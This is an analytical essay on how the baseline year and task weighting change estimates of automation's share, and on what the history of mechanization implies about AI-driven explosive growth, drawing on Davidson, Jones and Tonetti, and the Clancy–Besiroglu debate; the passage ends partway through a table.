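| Kind of work | Share of pay in 1800 | Who does it now | Share of people's pay now | Share of all income now |
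|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 60% | Machines | 0% | 5% |
| Making goods | 25% | Machines | 0% | 20% |
| Care and teaching | 15% | People | 40% | 30% |
| Work that did not exist in 1800 | – | People | 60% | 45% |

The last column counts what machines earn for their owners as well as what people earn.

With the 1800 weights, the automated share is 0.60 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.15 × 0, or 85%. The sum excludes the new work because it was not in the 1800 basket.

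Now suppose the basket contains only what people do for pay today. Care and teaching have a weight of 0.40 and the new work has 0.60, but m is 0 for both, so the automated share is zero. This result doesn't depend on the numbers in the table, because a task leaves the basket when machines take it over completely. A statistician who drew up a new basket every year would therefore report zero every year, however many tasks machines had taken over.

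If we instead weight every task, including those machines do, by its share of current income, the automated share is 5% + 20%, or 25%.

All three figures describe the same country at the same moment, so one person may report 85% and another zero even if they agree on every fact about its machines.

The zero is a particular problem for forecasts about what AI could do. Measured on people's current work, the share that AI could do is above zero only if there is a backlog of tasks that AI could do but people still do. If firms handed over each task within weeks of AI becoming able to do it, the share would stay near zero even as AI transformed the economy. A share of 20% would reflect firms' slowness to adopt AI as much as AI's capability.

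The 69% figure does not show that machines have passed Davidson's 20% milestone, because the 69% refers to the work of 1800 and the 20% to the work of 2020. The critic's main comparison is still reasonable, since each basket lists what people did in its own baseline year and each share therefore starts at about zero. It is fair to ask whether a rise to 69% on the 2020 basket would resemble the earlier rise on the 1800 basket. Naming the years makes that question clear but does not answer it.

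### Payments to machines

The 25% in the invented country is also capital's share of income, meaning the part that goes to the owners of machines. The task model that Jones and Tonetti use shows why the two figures must be equal. A firm in their model gives each task either to machines or to workers, whichever costs less. If machines do the task, everything that the task earns goes to the machines' owners, so

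current weight of an automated task = rent paid for the machines that do it ÷ value of all output

Adding up these weights over all automated tasks gives

current weight of all automated tasks = rent paid for all machines ÷ value of all output

and the right-hand side is capital's share of income.

The result requires firms to compete, so that payments match the value each task adds. It also requires each task to be done entirely by machines or entirely by people. On a wheat farm, harvesting takes both a combine and a driver, so the income from it is split between the combine's owner and the driver. Official figures for capital income also include rents on houses and the extra profits of firms with little competition, neither of which counts as automation.

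Even where the result holds exactly, capital's share is a poor guide to how far automation has gone. Jones and Tonetti distinguish it from the proportion of tasks that machines do, which they call β. They credit B. Jones and X. Liu (2024) with showing that automation raises capital's share while improvements in machines lower it. These effects can cancel, so capital's share can stay the same for decades while machines take over more tasks.

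Suppose machines in the invented country take over teaching, which accounts for 10% of all income today and accounted for 5% in 1800. Capital's share rises from 25% to 35%. If machines then improve until food, goods and lessons are all much cheaper, capital's share might fall back to 25%. The automated share measured with 1800 weights rises from 85% to 90% and stays there.

### Why the weights move

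Better machines lower the weight of the tasks they do because people don't spend all the savings on more of the same thing. When food becomes cheaper, a family eats somewhat more and better, but it spends most of the savings on other things.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti assume that it is below one, so extra output of one task is a poor replacement for another. For illustration, set it at 0.5, let a group of automated tasks earn 20% of income, and suppose that machines become able to do ten times as much of them. The output of all other tasks stays the same. In a simple version of the model, with total output starting at 1,

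new total output = 1 ÷ (0.2 ÷ 10 + 0.8) ≈ 1.22

new weight of the automated tasks = (0.2 ÷ 10) ÷ (0.2 ÷ 10 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

People get ten times as much from these tasks, but their weight falls from 20% to 2.4%. Anyone using current weights would conclude that automation had almost disappeared, even though people had not taken back any of the tasks.

New work also lowers the current weight of old tasks, even if their prices do not change. In the invented country, the tasks of 1800 account for 55% of today's income, and 25 of those 55 points go to machines. If we left out the new work, the automated share at current weights would be 25 ÷ 55, or about 45%. So cheaper food and goods explain the fall from 85% to about 45%, and new work explains the further fall to 25%.

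Some new tasks, such as carrying a video call across an ocean, were never done by people. A machine that does such a task adds to capital's share of income, but it cannot raise the automated share of any basket of human work.

The number of tasks that count as new depends partly on how broadly each task is defined. Jones and Tonetti mention repairing a computer and entering data into a spreadsheet as tasks that did not always exist. Their model still uses a fixed list of tasks, partly because adding a task can reduce output when every task is essential, which would be an odd effect for an invention. They also tried a version in which new goods bring new tasks, but it was much more complicated and made many of the same predictions.

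Broad task names remain usable as work changes, but they make automation harder to measure. A basket of tasks from 1800 that includes "keep records" still covers someone who works with a spreadsheet, while one that includes "copy entries into a ledger with a quill" does not. However, people can easily agree that nobody copies ledgers by quill any more, while they would find it much harder to agree on whether machines now keep records.

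### Fixed and chained baskets

People who measure inflation face the same problem. A fixed-base price index tracks what one year's shopping list would cost in every later year. It is simple to understand, but it still includes candles after households have switched to electric light, and it leaves out light bulbs.

A chained index uses a recent shopping list for each year's change and multiplies the changes together. If prices rise by 3% on this year's list and by 2% on next year's, the chained index rises by about 5.1% over the two years, because 1.03 × 1.02 = 1.0506. New goods enter the index as soon as they appear on a list, but the index no longer gives the cost of any particular set of goods.

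One can chain an automated share in a similar way, by finding what share of the paid work at the start of each period people still do at its end, and multiplying these shares together. Suppose that machines in the invented country took over farming before 1900 and making goods afterwards. Farming earned 60% of pay in 1800, so people kept 40% of that year's work. If making goods earned half of all pay in 1900, people kept 50% of that year's work. Multiplying 0.40 by 0.50 gives 20%, so the chained automated share is 80%.

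This is close to the 85% calculated with 1800 weights, but only because of the numbers chosen for 1900. If making goods had accounted for a fifth of all pay in 1900, the chained share would be 1 − 0.40 × 0.80, or 68%.

The 80% total is hard to interpret because there has never been a year in which machines did 80% of the work on that year's list. The separate links are more useful for comparing the pace of automation in two periods. Machines took over 60% of people's work in one century and 50% in the next, each time measured against what people were doing when the century began.

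Complete automation is also a much stronger claim on a chained basket than on a fixed one. On the basket of 1800, the automated share reaches 100% once machines take over care and teaching, even if everybody still has a full-time job writing software or editing films. A chained share reaches 100% only if machines take over, within a single period, everything people were doing when that period began, including the new work.

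Jones and Tonetti assume that tasks never go back from machines to people. Under that assumption, neither the fixed-basket share nor the chained share can fall, though capital's share of income still can. For a public forecast, a fixed basket also has the advantage that everyone can see the list of tasks before the forecast begins, whereas a chained share needs a new survey of work for every link.

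### Davidson's basket of 2020

Davidson chose a fixed basket of tasks, weighted by what people earned doing them in 2020. Nobody was paid in 2020 for tasks that software already did, so those tasks have no weight and the automated share starts at zero.

The *Takeoff speeds report* measures AI's contribution to cognitive work in much the same way, by comparing actual output with what people would produce without any AI developed after 2020. The baseline includes older AI because people were already using it.

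Davidson borrows a picture from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which AI's abilities rise like a tide over a landscape of tasks. In Davidson's version, each task's area is proportional to its economic value in 2020. If someone redrew this map every year with current values, the area of the flooded tasks would shrink and new tasks would add land elsewhere. The point at which 20% of the land is under water would keep moving, and the time from 20% to 100% would have no clear meaning. Using 2020 values throughout prevents this. Davidson also uses 2020 as the baseline for computing power, measuring a training run by the amount of computation it would have taken with that year's algorithms.

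One part of his definition can still change over time, because AI has to be able to replace everyone who does a task, and the number of people doing it can change. In his example, people around the world write a billion emails a day, so AI would have to write more than a billion equally good ones. If the workers who used to write emails switch to programming, it takes more AI to replace people at programming, even though programming keeps its 2020 weight.

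Davidson's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary of his simulations, weights tasks by their share of output in 2020, not by wages. In the task model, the two weights rank people's tasks in the same order, but a group of tasks that earns 20% of wages has a smaller share of output because machines earn part of the total. That share would be 15% in the invented country, where people earn three quarters of all income, and 10% on Davidson's assumption that about half of world output pays for labour.

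Under competition, a task's share of output also measures how much output responds to a small increase in that task. If tasks with a combined share of 20% increase by 1%, output rises by about 0.2%. This works only for small changes. In the earlier calculation, a tenfold increase in the tasks, or 900%, raised output by 22%, because their share fell as they became plentiful. Multiplying 900% by the 20% share would have given 180%. A 20% milestone therefore can't be converted directly into a growth forecast.

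The year also varies. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, the companion post from January 2023, weights tasks by their economic value in 2022, although it also refers to "2020 cognitive tasks". A set of slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, also uses 2022. The full study, published in June 2023, uses 2020. The two-year difference should matter little for a basket that covers the whole economy, although 2020 was unusual because lockdowns cut what people earned in restaurants, hotels and air travel.

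Which part of the economy the basket covers matters much more. In the companion post, Davidson gives a 25% chance that AI goes from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in the world economy in less than a year, assuming that it gets there by 2100. If he counts only tasks in AI research and development, the chance is 10%. The chances that it takes less than three years are 50% and 30%, respectively. These figures come from the same forecast of AI progress, but they differ because he expects AI to reach 20% of AI research tasks before it reaches 20% of the world's tasks. By the later date, AI research would already be moving faster.

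Davidson also judged AI's progress by its economic impact, which he put at less than $100 billion a year in early 2023. Automating 1% of tasks would be worth about $500 billion, so he concluded that AI probably couldn't readily automate even 1%. This check was reasonable at the time but could mislead later. If AI did 1% of the tasks of 2020 at a tenth of the old cost, its sellers might earn only $50 billion, and an estimate based on revenue would put the share at 0.1%. Davidson notes that revenue may be smaller than AI's effect on output. He also expects cheap AI to do more of each task than people did, which would raise revenue. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, so revenue is a weak substitute for checking the tasks.

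### Milestones without a year

Forecasters and AI companies often leave the year out. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It gives no year, country or method for weighing one kind of work against another. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates the wording to 2018 and reports that the company's newer principles put less emphasis on AGI.

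The charter may most naturally refer to the work of 2018, when the company adopted it, but someone reading it in 2026 could just as easily think of the work of 2026. If the baseline is the work of 1800, machines have already gone a long way towards doing "most" of it, although a tractor that needs a driver is not "highly autonomous".

If the phrase refers to whatever is economically valuable at the time, automating a task can make the milestone harder to reach. Once a system translates documents for almost nothing, translation has little economic value and hardly counts towards "most". A fixed year would prevent that, and would make it harder for a company to announce or deny that it had built AGI by choosing whichever reading suited it.

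If a milestone requires "all" tasks to be automated instead of "most", the tasks' weights no longer matter, because the automated share reaches 100% only when every task is automated. The list of tasks still matters. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers several times about when machines will be able to do all human work. Its *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, which contains the questions from its first Expert Survey on Progress in AI, defines full automation of labour as the point when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do the job better and more cheaply than workers. AI Impacts (2022) used the same opening words for the definition in a later survey.

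The questions ask what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, but they don't fix the list of occupations. A neighbouring question asks respondents to name an "existing human occupation" that will be among the last to become automatable, but the definition of full automation doesn't contain the word "existing". Suppose a new job, such as checking the work of AI systems, appears in 2040 and machines can't do it until 2060. If machines can do every older job by 2045, two researchers who agree completely about the future of AI could answer 2045 and 2060, depending on whether they count the new job.

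Naming a country would also help. A machine that is cheaper than a Norwegian worker may cost more than an Ethiopian worker, so the date at which machines become cheaper depends on whose wages the respondent has in mind.

Davidson's 100% has a similar gap despite its baseline year. The 2020 basket covers every cognitive task people did for pay in that year. But he also describes the end point as AI that can do "virtually all cognitive tasks that a human can do". That description has no baseline year, so it would include tasks that people first take up in 2035. AI could reach the two end points at almost the same time if it is general enough to learn new tasks as quickly as people do, but otherwise they could be years apart.

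*What percent of workforce tasks performed in 2025 by humans will be…* (2025), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, asks how much of the work people did in 2025 will be "primarily automated" in the United States in 2029. This short wording gives a baseline year, a country and a target date, and it excludes tasks that machines already did in 2025. The word "primarily" also makes some allowance for tasks that machines do only in part. The question still needs a rule for weighting tasks, since weighting by hours and by wages can give different shares, as it did in the bakery.

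An older question on the site, Metaculus' *What % of current workers will be replaced by AI systems performing…* (2024), asks about 2030, but readers have to infer the year "current" refers to from its opening date, October 2024. The median forecast is about 14%, which isn't comparable to a share of tasks because the question counts workers. Machines could do a quarter of every worker's tasks without replacing anyone, or replace a quarter of workers by doing all of their tasks.

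### Writing a milestone that someone can check

A usable milestone has to specify the baseline year, the place, the list of tasks and how to weight them. It also has to specify whether machines from before the baseline year count and how to treat tasks that appear later. Like any forecast about automation, it must specify whether machines have to do the tasks or only be able to do them.

The list can start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what people do in each occupation. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) drew more than 3,000 tasks from it and collected over 17,000 evaluations of AI's work from people who do those jobs. They chose tasks that involve text, so the results can't cover most of what a nurse or a roofer does. Epoch AI suggests a smaller exercise, in which people pick real tasks from their own work and regularly check how well AI can do them. Tests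 like these can supply m, the part of the formula about machines. The weights require separate information on how long people spend on each task and what they earn.

"AI will be able to automate 20% of tasks by 2035" could then become:

> By the end of 2035, AI could readily automate tasks that accounted for 20% of all US wages in 2025. The tasks are those in the O*NET database at the end of 2025, and a survey from the same year provides the time that workers spent on each. The 20% excludes tasks that machines already did in 2025 and tasks that first appear after 2025. Forecasters will separately report the share of all wages that people earn from the new tasks in 2035.

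"Readily automate" has Davidson's meaning here, which allows a year for reorganising the work. Experts could still disagree about whether a particular task meets this standard, but they would be judging the same list of tasks.

The new version is much longer and would need an expensive survey. Its basket will also become outdated. By 2045 it may give a large weight to tasks that hardly anyone needs, and none to tasks that have become common since 2025. The basket of 1800 has the same problem in an extreme form. In the invented country, it leaves out work that now earns 45% of all income, so an 85% share doesn't measure how well machines could do that work.

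Reporting the pay for new tasks separately shows how quickly the basket of tasks is becoming outdated. A statistician can also create a new basket every ten years, as long as the old series continues beside it. If machines in 2035 do 40% of the work of 2025, a new basket of the tasks people are paid to do in 2035 would still start at zero. Joining the two series would then show automation falling from 40% to zero that year, even though no machine had stopped working.

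## What growth did while the old tasks were mechanized

The critic's second step is to claim that growth did not explode while machines took over the work of 1800. Like the share of tasks automated, this claim needs a baseline. The critic compares past growth with the 2% a year that is now normal in rich countries, but someone living in 1800 would have compared it with the much slower growth of the eighteenth century.

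### Two percent a year

American income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, according to Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). His list of what arrived in that time, quoted in the Conversable Economist blog post *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), includes electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Apparently none of them changed the long-run growth rate.

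The 2% figure covers the period since about 1870, when Americans had already been using reapers and threshing machines for decades. *Notes and Comments on Long-run Historical U.S. Economic Growth*, a college handout, goes back to 1790. All its figures are percentages per year, after inflation.

| Period | Output per person | Population | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1790–1820 | 1.06 | 3.00 | 4.05 |
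| 1820–1850 | 1.11 | 2.90 | 4.00 |
| 1850–1880 | 1.35 | 2.50 | 3.86 |
| 1880–1910 | 1.47 | 1.96 | 3.43 |
| 1910–1940 | 0.95 | 1.21 | 2.16 |
| 1940–1970 | 2.07 | 1.57 | 3.64 |
| 1970–2012 | 1.94 | 1.04 | 2.98 |

The growth rate of output per person roughly doubled over the two centuries, with a dip in the period that includes the Great Depression. Total output grew more slowly at the end than at the beginning because population growth fell from 3% a year to 1%.

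The measured growth rate depends on the dates chosen. The handout puts growth in output per person at 2.17% a year for 1900–2012 and 3.04% for 1930–1970, a period that starts as the Depression begins and ends after a long boom. It fits a separate trend to each period, so the rates for short periods don't average out to the long-run rate. Even the 3.04% rate is less than a sixth of the 20% a year that would count as explosive.

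Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) reports that world output per person rose by 1,271% between 1820 and 2020, or nearly fourteenfold. The project is a database of historical incomes built jointly by many researchers. In its 2020 edition, American output per person in 2018 was about 22 times its 1800 level, and British output per person about 11 times. Those increases required average growth of only 1.4% and 1.1% a year.

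Nobody knows precisely how much American income has grown since 1800. Another series, by Louis Johnston and Samuel Williamson, shows growth of about 1.7% a year since 1790. From 1800 to 2018, that rate would multiply income by about 41. The two series differ by only 0.3 percentage points a year, but compounding over 218 years makes one total nearly twice the other.

Countries that mechanized later could use machines that others had already invented, and some of them grew much faster. South Korea's output per person rose about twelvefold between 1960 and 1995 on the Maddison Project's figures, or 7.4% a year. Britain took more than two centuries to achieve a slightly smaller rise. South Korea also expanded its schools and exports in those years, so machines don't account for all of the rise. Its growth is a better test of the critic's claim than steady American growth, but it was still little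 more than a third of the explosive rate.

Machines may have affected the growth rate even though it stayed steady. In slides for a talk on his essay, Jones suggests that the great inventions may have kept growth from slowing down. If so, AI could be the next such invention, holding growth at 2% for a while longer. He calls this view pessimistic but possible.

### The same record seen from 1800

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson uses data from the economist David Roodman to calculate how long world output took to double at different times. The last column below converts Davidson's doubling times into yearly growth.

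| Year | Doubling time of world output | Equivalent growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 539 years | 0.13% |
| 1820 | 223 years | 0.31% |
| 1870 | 83 years | 0.84% |
| 1913 | 33 years | 2.1% |
| 1940 | 31 years | 2.3% |
| 1962 | 26 years | 2.7% |
| 1977 | 15 years | 4.7% |
| 2000 | 23 years | 3.1% |
| 2019 | 19 years | 3.7% |

Each row seems to give the average pace since the previous row. The 223 years beside 1820 therefore apply to growth from 1500 to 1820, before machines had spread far, and the 83 years to growth from 1820 to 1870.

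World output grew about twelve times as fast in the most recent period as it did between 1500 and 1820. Davidson's example of a transformative change is a roughly tenfold rise in the growth rate, so the critic's counterexample is also the standard case of what Davidson is forecasting.

The usual definition of explosive growth has the same problem, because it means growth ten times faster than today's. A forecaster applying that rule in 1820 would have set the threshold at about 3% a year for world output. Growth exceeded that threshold between 1962 and 1977, and stayed above it for longer than the decade Besiroglu requires.

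Between the rows for 1820 and 1913, the doubling time fell to about a seventh of what it had been. If today's doubling time of 19 years fell by the same proportion, it would be 2.8 years. Growth would then be about 28% a year, which almost meets the modern definition of explosive growth. This is only arithmetic, since growth need not change by the same proportion twice.

These figures for world output include population growth. If the population doubles and nobody becomes richer, output doubles too. Growth per person is a fairer measure of what machines did, and by that measure, how much growth sped up varies greatly from place to place.

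| Place | Earlier growth per person | Recent growth per person | Recent ÷ earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.6% (1650–1774) | 1.9% (1970–2012) | about 3 |
| Britain | 0.3% (1700–1800) | 1.8% (1960–2018) | about 5 |
| World | 0.05% (1500–1820) | 1.8% (1973–2008) | about 35 |

The early American figure comes from McCusker's *Gross domestic product*, a table of colonial statistics, and may be too high. Rosenbloom and Weiss (2013), in *Economic Growth in the Mid Atlantic Region*, found that output per person in that region grew more slowly between 1720 and 1800 than historians commonly assumed. If the same was true of the other colonies, growth later sped up more than threefold.

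America is also an unusual place to look for the effect of machines, because its growth until about 1870 came partly from newly settled territory, according to the Maddison Project notes reproduced in Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024). The eighteenth-century income estimates cover only the settlers, not indigenous people. Britain is a better test because it industrialized first and had no frontier to settle at home, although its factories had started to mechanize spinning before 1800.

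The world ratio of 35 relies on Angus Maddison's 2007 estimates, and it is sensitive to small changes in the earlier growth rate because that rate is close to zero. If growth between 1500 and 1820 had been 0.1% a year instead of 0.05%, the ratio would be about 18. A roughly tenfold rise in the growth rate therefore describes world output reasonably well, but it is too high for Britain and the United States alone.

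All the early figures are uncertain. As Our World in Data notes, no official statistics fully covered any country's output before 1900. For earlier centuries, researchers often infer income from wages and the share of people who lived in towns. But even if world output per person in 1820 had been twice the current estimate, it would still have risen about sevenfold by 2020.

The critic's better reply is that the acceleration ended long ago. In Davidson's table, the doubling time fell by a factor of 2 to 3 at each step from 1100 to 1913. No later step has cut it by even half, and the shortest doubling time is 15 years, listed for 1977. Farmers bought most of their tractors, households most of their washing machines and offices all of their computers after 1913. If mechanization reliably multiplied the growth rate, we would expect these machines to have multiplied it too.

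Davidson expects larger steps from AI. His best guess is that the doubling time will shorten by a factor of 3 or 4 a couple of times, and then by slightly less than 2 at each later step. So even on the reading that favours him, the industrial revolution is a precedent for a somewhat gentler acceleration than he forecasts, spread over about a century.

### How much of the speed-up came from machines

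Anyone who treats mechanization as the model case assumes that machines caused growth to accelerate. Machines spread at the same time as coal, long-distance trade, scientific knowledge and new political and legal institutions, and historians disagree about how much each contributed.

One explanation starts with land. Before industry, people got their food, firewood, animal feed and most of their clothing fibre from land, and a growing population had to share a fixed amount of it. In a simple model with only land and labour,

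growth of output per person ≈ productivity growth − (land's share of income × population growth)

Suppose productivity grows by 0.5% a year and population by 1%. If landowners receive 40% of all income, output per person grows by 0.1% a year. If land becomes less important and its share falls to 10%, output per person grows by 0.4% a year, four times as fast, even though productivity growth hasn't changed.

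Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson (2025) fitted a more detailed model to centuries of English records. Until 1600, wages rose only when the population fell, which suggests that productivity was not growing. Productivity then grew for two centuries, and around 1800 total output began to grow much faster. They attribute a large part of this acceleration to production becoming less dependent on land.

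Their evidence includes land rents and wages. England's population and its stock of buildings and equipment grew quickly from 1750. In the old economy this would have made land scarcer and sent rents soaring, but rents hardly rose. The population grew by about 45% between 1750 and 1800, which in medieval times would have cut wages by more than a quarter, but wages stagnated.

Coal is the most obvious reason land mattered less. A mine takes up little land, while getting the same energy from firewood or horses requires large areas of woodland and pasture. Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke (2020) found that being close to a coalfield drove much of the growth of European cities, but only after 1750, which fits the spread of steam power.

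Coal and mechanization are hard to separate, however, because a steam engine uses coal to do work that people and animals did before. Suppose an engine and a power loom together produce an extra fifty yards of cloth a day, and removing either one would eliminate the whole gain. All fifty yards could be credited to either one, so there is no single answer to what percentage of the gain came from machines.

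Machines were not the only source of growth. English productivity began to grow about 150 years before the spinning jenny. Steam and water power may account for only about a third of the productivity gain in the factories that Wright surveyed, and antibiotics let people live longer without automating a doctor's work. Jones and Tonetti try to divide American growth since 1950 among its sources, but the records of work in 1800 are too sparse for a similar calculation.

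This makes the industrial revolution a weaker model for AI, because a tenfold acceleration with many causes doesn't show that automation alone could produce one. But it also makes the critic's inference less certain, because other forces, such as the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, may have slowed growth while machines sped it up. In that case, automation would have had a large effect even though growth held steady at 2%.

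### What the price of light adds

The growth record relies on gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces for sale, adjusted for inflation. If statisticians overestimate inflation, they underestimate growth, and the critic's 2% might be too low.

The best-known evidence for such an error concerns artificial light. The economist William Nordhaus burned 9 kilograms of wood and measured the firelight with a light meter, as the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes. He then measured the light from a Roman lamp filled with sesame oil. These measurements let him compare ancient and modern lighting by the amount of light people got.

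Lighting became far more efficient. A candle made from sperm whale wax gave about 0.1 lumens of light per watt of power, according to Nordhaus's figures in *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now*, an article on the advocacy site Human Progress. An electric bulb of 1883 gave 2.6, and a compact fluorescent lamp of 1992 gave about 68.

An ordinary price index misses much of the fall in the price of light. It tracks the prices of candles, lamp oil and electricity, but people buy these for the light they give. Suppose a new bulb gives ten times as much light from the same electricity, and the price of electricity doesn't change. The index records no fall in price, although the electricity for a given amount of light now costs a tenth as much.

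In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality*, Nordhaus (1994) compared a traditional price index for light with one based on the light itself. He found that the traditional index understated the growth in lighting output since the beginning of the nineteenth century by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

Even an error this large does not overturn the second step. A factor of 1,600 over about 190 years is an error of roughly four percentage points a year. Bread and haircuts clearly did not improve as much as light did, but even if statisticians had missed that much improvement in every good, true growth would have been about 6% a year instead of 2%. That is less than a third of the explosive rate.

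The effect on the total rise in income could be much more important. Suppose one twentieth of people's spending went on goods that improved as much as light did, and the official figures missed the improvement. Yearly growth would then have been about 0.2 percentage points higher than the official figure. That difference is easy to overlook, but over two centuries it would make the total rise in income nearly 50% larger.

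GDP also leaves out unpaid housework, so the hours that piped water and washing machines saved at home don't count as growth, even though these chores belong in the basket of 1800. But GDP overstates growth when a family starts buying bread instead of baking it, because measured output rises even if everyone eats the same amount. Neither error could plausibly account for the 18 percentage points a year between recorded growth and explosive growth.

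The critic's second step is therefore right about yearly growth rates. In the leading economies, growth in output per person rose from 1% or less to about 2% over more than a century. But the average American now produces more than twenty times as much as in 1800, so this history doesn't support the idea that automating most tasks leaves an economy much as it was.

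## Speed: the same share over ten years or two hundred

In the third step of the argument, the critic assumes that automating most of today's tasks would be the same kind of change as automating most of those of 1800. Davidson's first reply is that automating today's tasks could happen much faster. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he writes that economic models predict at least a tenfold rise in output per person when machines take over 90% of tasks. That rise might mean growth of 1% a year if spread over 300 years, but it would mean more than 20% a year over ten. Davidson can therefore accept that machines such as reapers, looms and washing machines have automated most tasks of 1800 and still expect AI to bring explosive growth.

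### Where the tenfold gain comes from

A hypothetical economy has ten tasks and 100 workers, ten on each task. Every unit of output takes one unit of each task, so doing more of nine tasks is useless without doing more of the tenth. Machines then take over nine of the tasks, and the 90 displaced workers move to the remaining one. That task now has 100 workers instead of ten, so ten times as much of it gets done. If companies also build enough machines to do ten times as much of the other nine tasks, output rises tenfold with the same number of people.

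For any automated share s, all the workers crowd into the remaining 1 − s of the tasks, so

gain in output = 1 ÷ (1 − s)

If the change takes T years, the average growth it brings is

yearly growth = (gain in output)^(1/T) − 1

| Automated share | Gain in output | Growth per year over 200 years | Over 30 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 0.3% | 2.3% | 7.2% |
| 75% | 4 times | 0.7% | 4.7% | 14.9% |
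| 90% | 10 times | 1.2% | 8.0% | 25.9% |

Only the last figure in the table passes 20% a year, the threshold for explosive growth in output per person. Besiroglu also requires explosive growth to last a decade, and ten years at 20% would multiply output by 6.2. By this formula, machines would have to take over about 84% of tasks in those ten years. Automating half of all tasks in three years would bring growth of 26% a year, but that growth would not last long enough to count as explosive.

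Applied to the past two centuries, the formula correctly predicts no explosion in growth. The middle estimate for the United States, leaving out housework as GDP does, was that machines have taken over 81% of the work of 1800. That implies a 5.3-fold gain, or about 0.8% a year over two centuries. Recorded income per person rose about 22-fold, which leaves a factor of about four for schooling, new goods, better machines and everything else.

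The tenfold rise in output depends on several assumptions. Somebody has to build the machines, and the machines have to do ten times as much of the automated work as people did. Nothing else, such as farmland, electricity or copper, can run short. The displaced workers also have to move to the tenth task. If only half of the 90 did, that task would have 55 workers, and output would rise to five and a half times its original level. If none did, output wouldn't rise at all.

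These assumptions are easier to believe over two centuries than over ten years. A thresher's grandchildren could grow up to do other work. In a ten-year transition, most people would have to change their work mid-career while companies built enormous amounts of new equipment. The gain in the table is the same however long the change takes, but a faster change may well bring a smaller gain.

### Could earlier machines have multiplied as fast?

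Clancy and Besiroglu largely debated whether the history of machines is evidence against a fast change. Besiroglu argued that AI could greatly raise output even if people kept a quarter of the tasks, because companies could run huge numbers of digital workers while people concentrated on the rest. Clancy replied that companies could in principle also have built as many cranes and industrial robots as they liked, and that the workers those machines replaced did move to other jobs. The incentive to automate also grew, since wages rose and a richer country spent more on research, yet growth stayed at about 2%.

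Clancy explained this with a simplified version of a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In the model, inventing new technology requires many tasks, and inventors can't skip any. Inventions get harder to make, so each task takes 1% more hours every year. Each year, machines also take over 1% of the tasks people still do, and the freed workers move to the remaining tasks, which each get 1% more labour. The two changes cancel out, and growth stays at 2%.

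At that pace, machines need about 70 years to take over half of the original tasks and about 230 years to take over 90%. The estimate of 81% for American work since 1800 implies a slightly slower pace, about 0.7% of the remaining tasks a year, so Clancy's model fits the history reasonably well. If machines took over 10% of the remaining tasks every year, the growth rate itself would rise by about 10% a year, going from 2% to 20% in about 24 years. This assumes that faster invention wouldn't make the next inventions harder to find, but it probably would.

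Besiroglu explained the steady growth differently. He argued that each older machine took over a small part of production, brought modest benefits, and required firms to make many expensive changes at the same time before they could use it. AI that can do whatever a person can do might take over many tasks at once, with fewer changes to how people already work. Engineers also had to invent each older machine, whereas developers can improve AI partly by buying more computing power.

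He supported this with the growth of computing power used to train AI, which he said had doubled every six months over the previous decade and grown about 100-million-fold. Those figures don't agree, because twenty doublings give only about a million-fold increase, though either increase would be very large. He concluded from this trend that there would be enough computing power to automate 90% of tasks no more than a few decades after there was enough for the first 20%.

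A few decades may not be fast enough for explosive growth. Going from 20% to 90% automation cuts the share of tasks left to people from 80% to 10%, which Davidson's formula converts to an eightfold gain, or about 7% a year over thirty years. Explosive growth over that long would require a larger gain than the formula gives. Besiroglu thinks automation would bring one, and suggested an increase of ten to a hundred times even if people keep 25% of the tasks.

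Clancy pointed out that the huge increase in computing power hadn't yet sped up economic growth. He expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow the spread of AI. A robot might have to learn some jobs at the pace of a human apprentice, because nobody has recorded the data it would need. Drug companies have to run clinical trials, and lawyers and plumbers need licences. Besiroglu thought AI could shorten some of these delays. For example, engineers could launch a hundred rocket designs at about the same time instead of waiting for one to blow up before building the next. Clancy found many of Besiroglu's answers speculative.

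Clancy and Besiroglu agree that explosive growth most likely needs faster or complete automation. Clancy's history covers a period when machines took over a little under 1% of the remaining work each year, so we can't infer from it what ten times that pace would do. It is better evidence about whether the pace will rise. For two hundred years, firms have had strong reasons to automate faster, but they haven't sustained a faster pace for long.

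Catch-up growth, such as South Korea's 7.4% a year, is a partial test of faster change. Clancy accepts that such episodes make explosive growth more plausible, but he notes that economists don't usually attribute them to a sudden influx of intelligence. These countries were also adopting known technology, so their growth doesn't show how fast the leading countries can invent and adopt something new.

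### A one-time jump in output

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, explain why the gain could be larger than Davidson's formula suggests. They argue that even if AI never raises the long-run growth rate, it could cause a single large rise in output, which economists call a level effect. If the rise happened quickly enough, growth would be explosive while it lasted. Their definition of explosive growth requires only one year in which world output is more than 30% above its previous peak, so a short burst can count.

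They write f for the share of tasks that people still do, and they assume that machines can do practically unlimited amounts of the rest. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, their result can be written as

gain in output = (1 ÷ f)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

When σ is zero, no amount of one task can make up for a shortage of another, and the formula becomes Davidson's. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 2, so his tenfold gain becomes hundredfold. People still do only ten times as much of the remaining tasks, but abundant machine output partly makes up for the scarcity of human work.

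The table shows how large the gain would be and the longest time it could take while still averaging 20% growth a year.

| Tasks left to people | σ = 0 | σ = 1/3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 times, 8 years | 8 times, 11 years | 16 times, 15 years |
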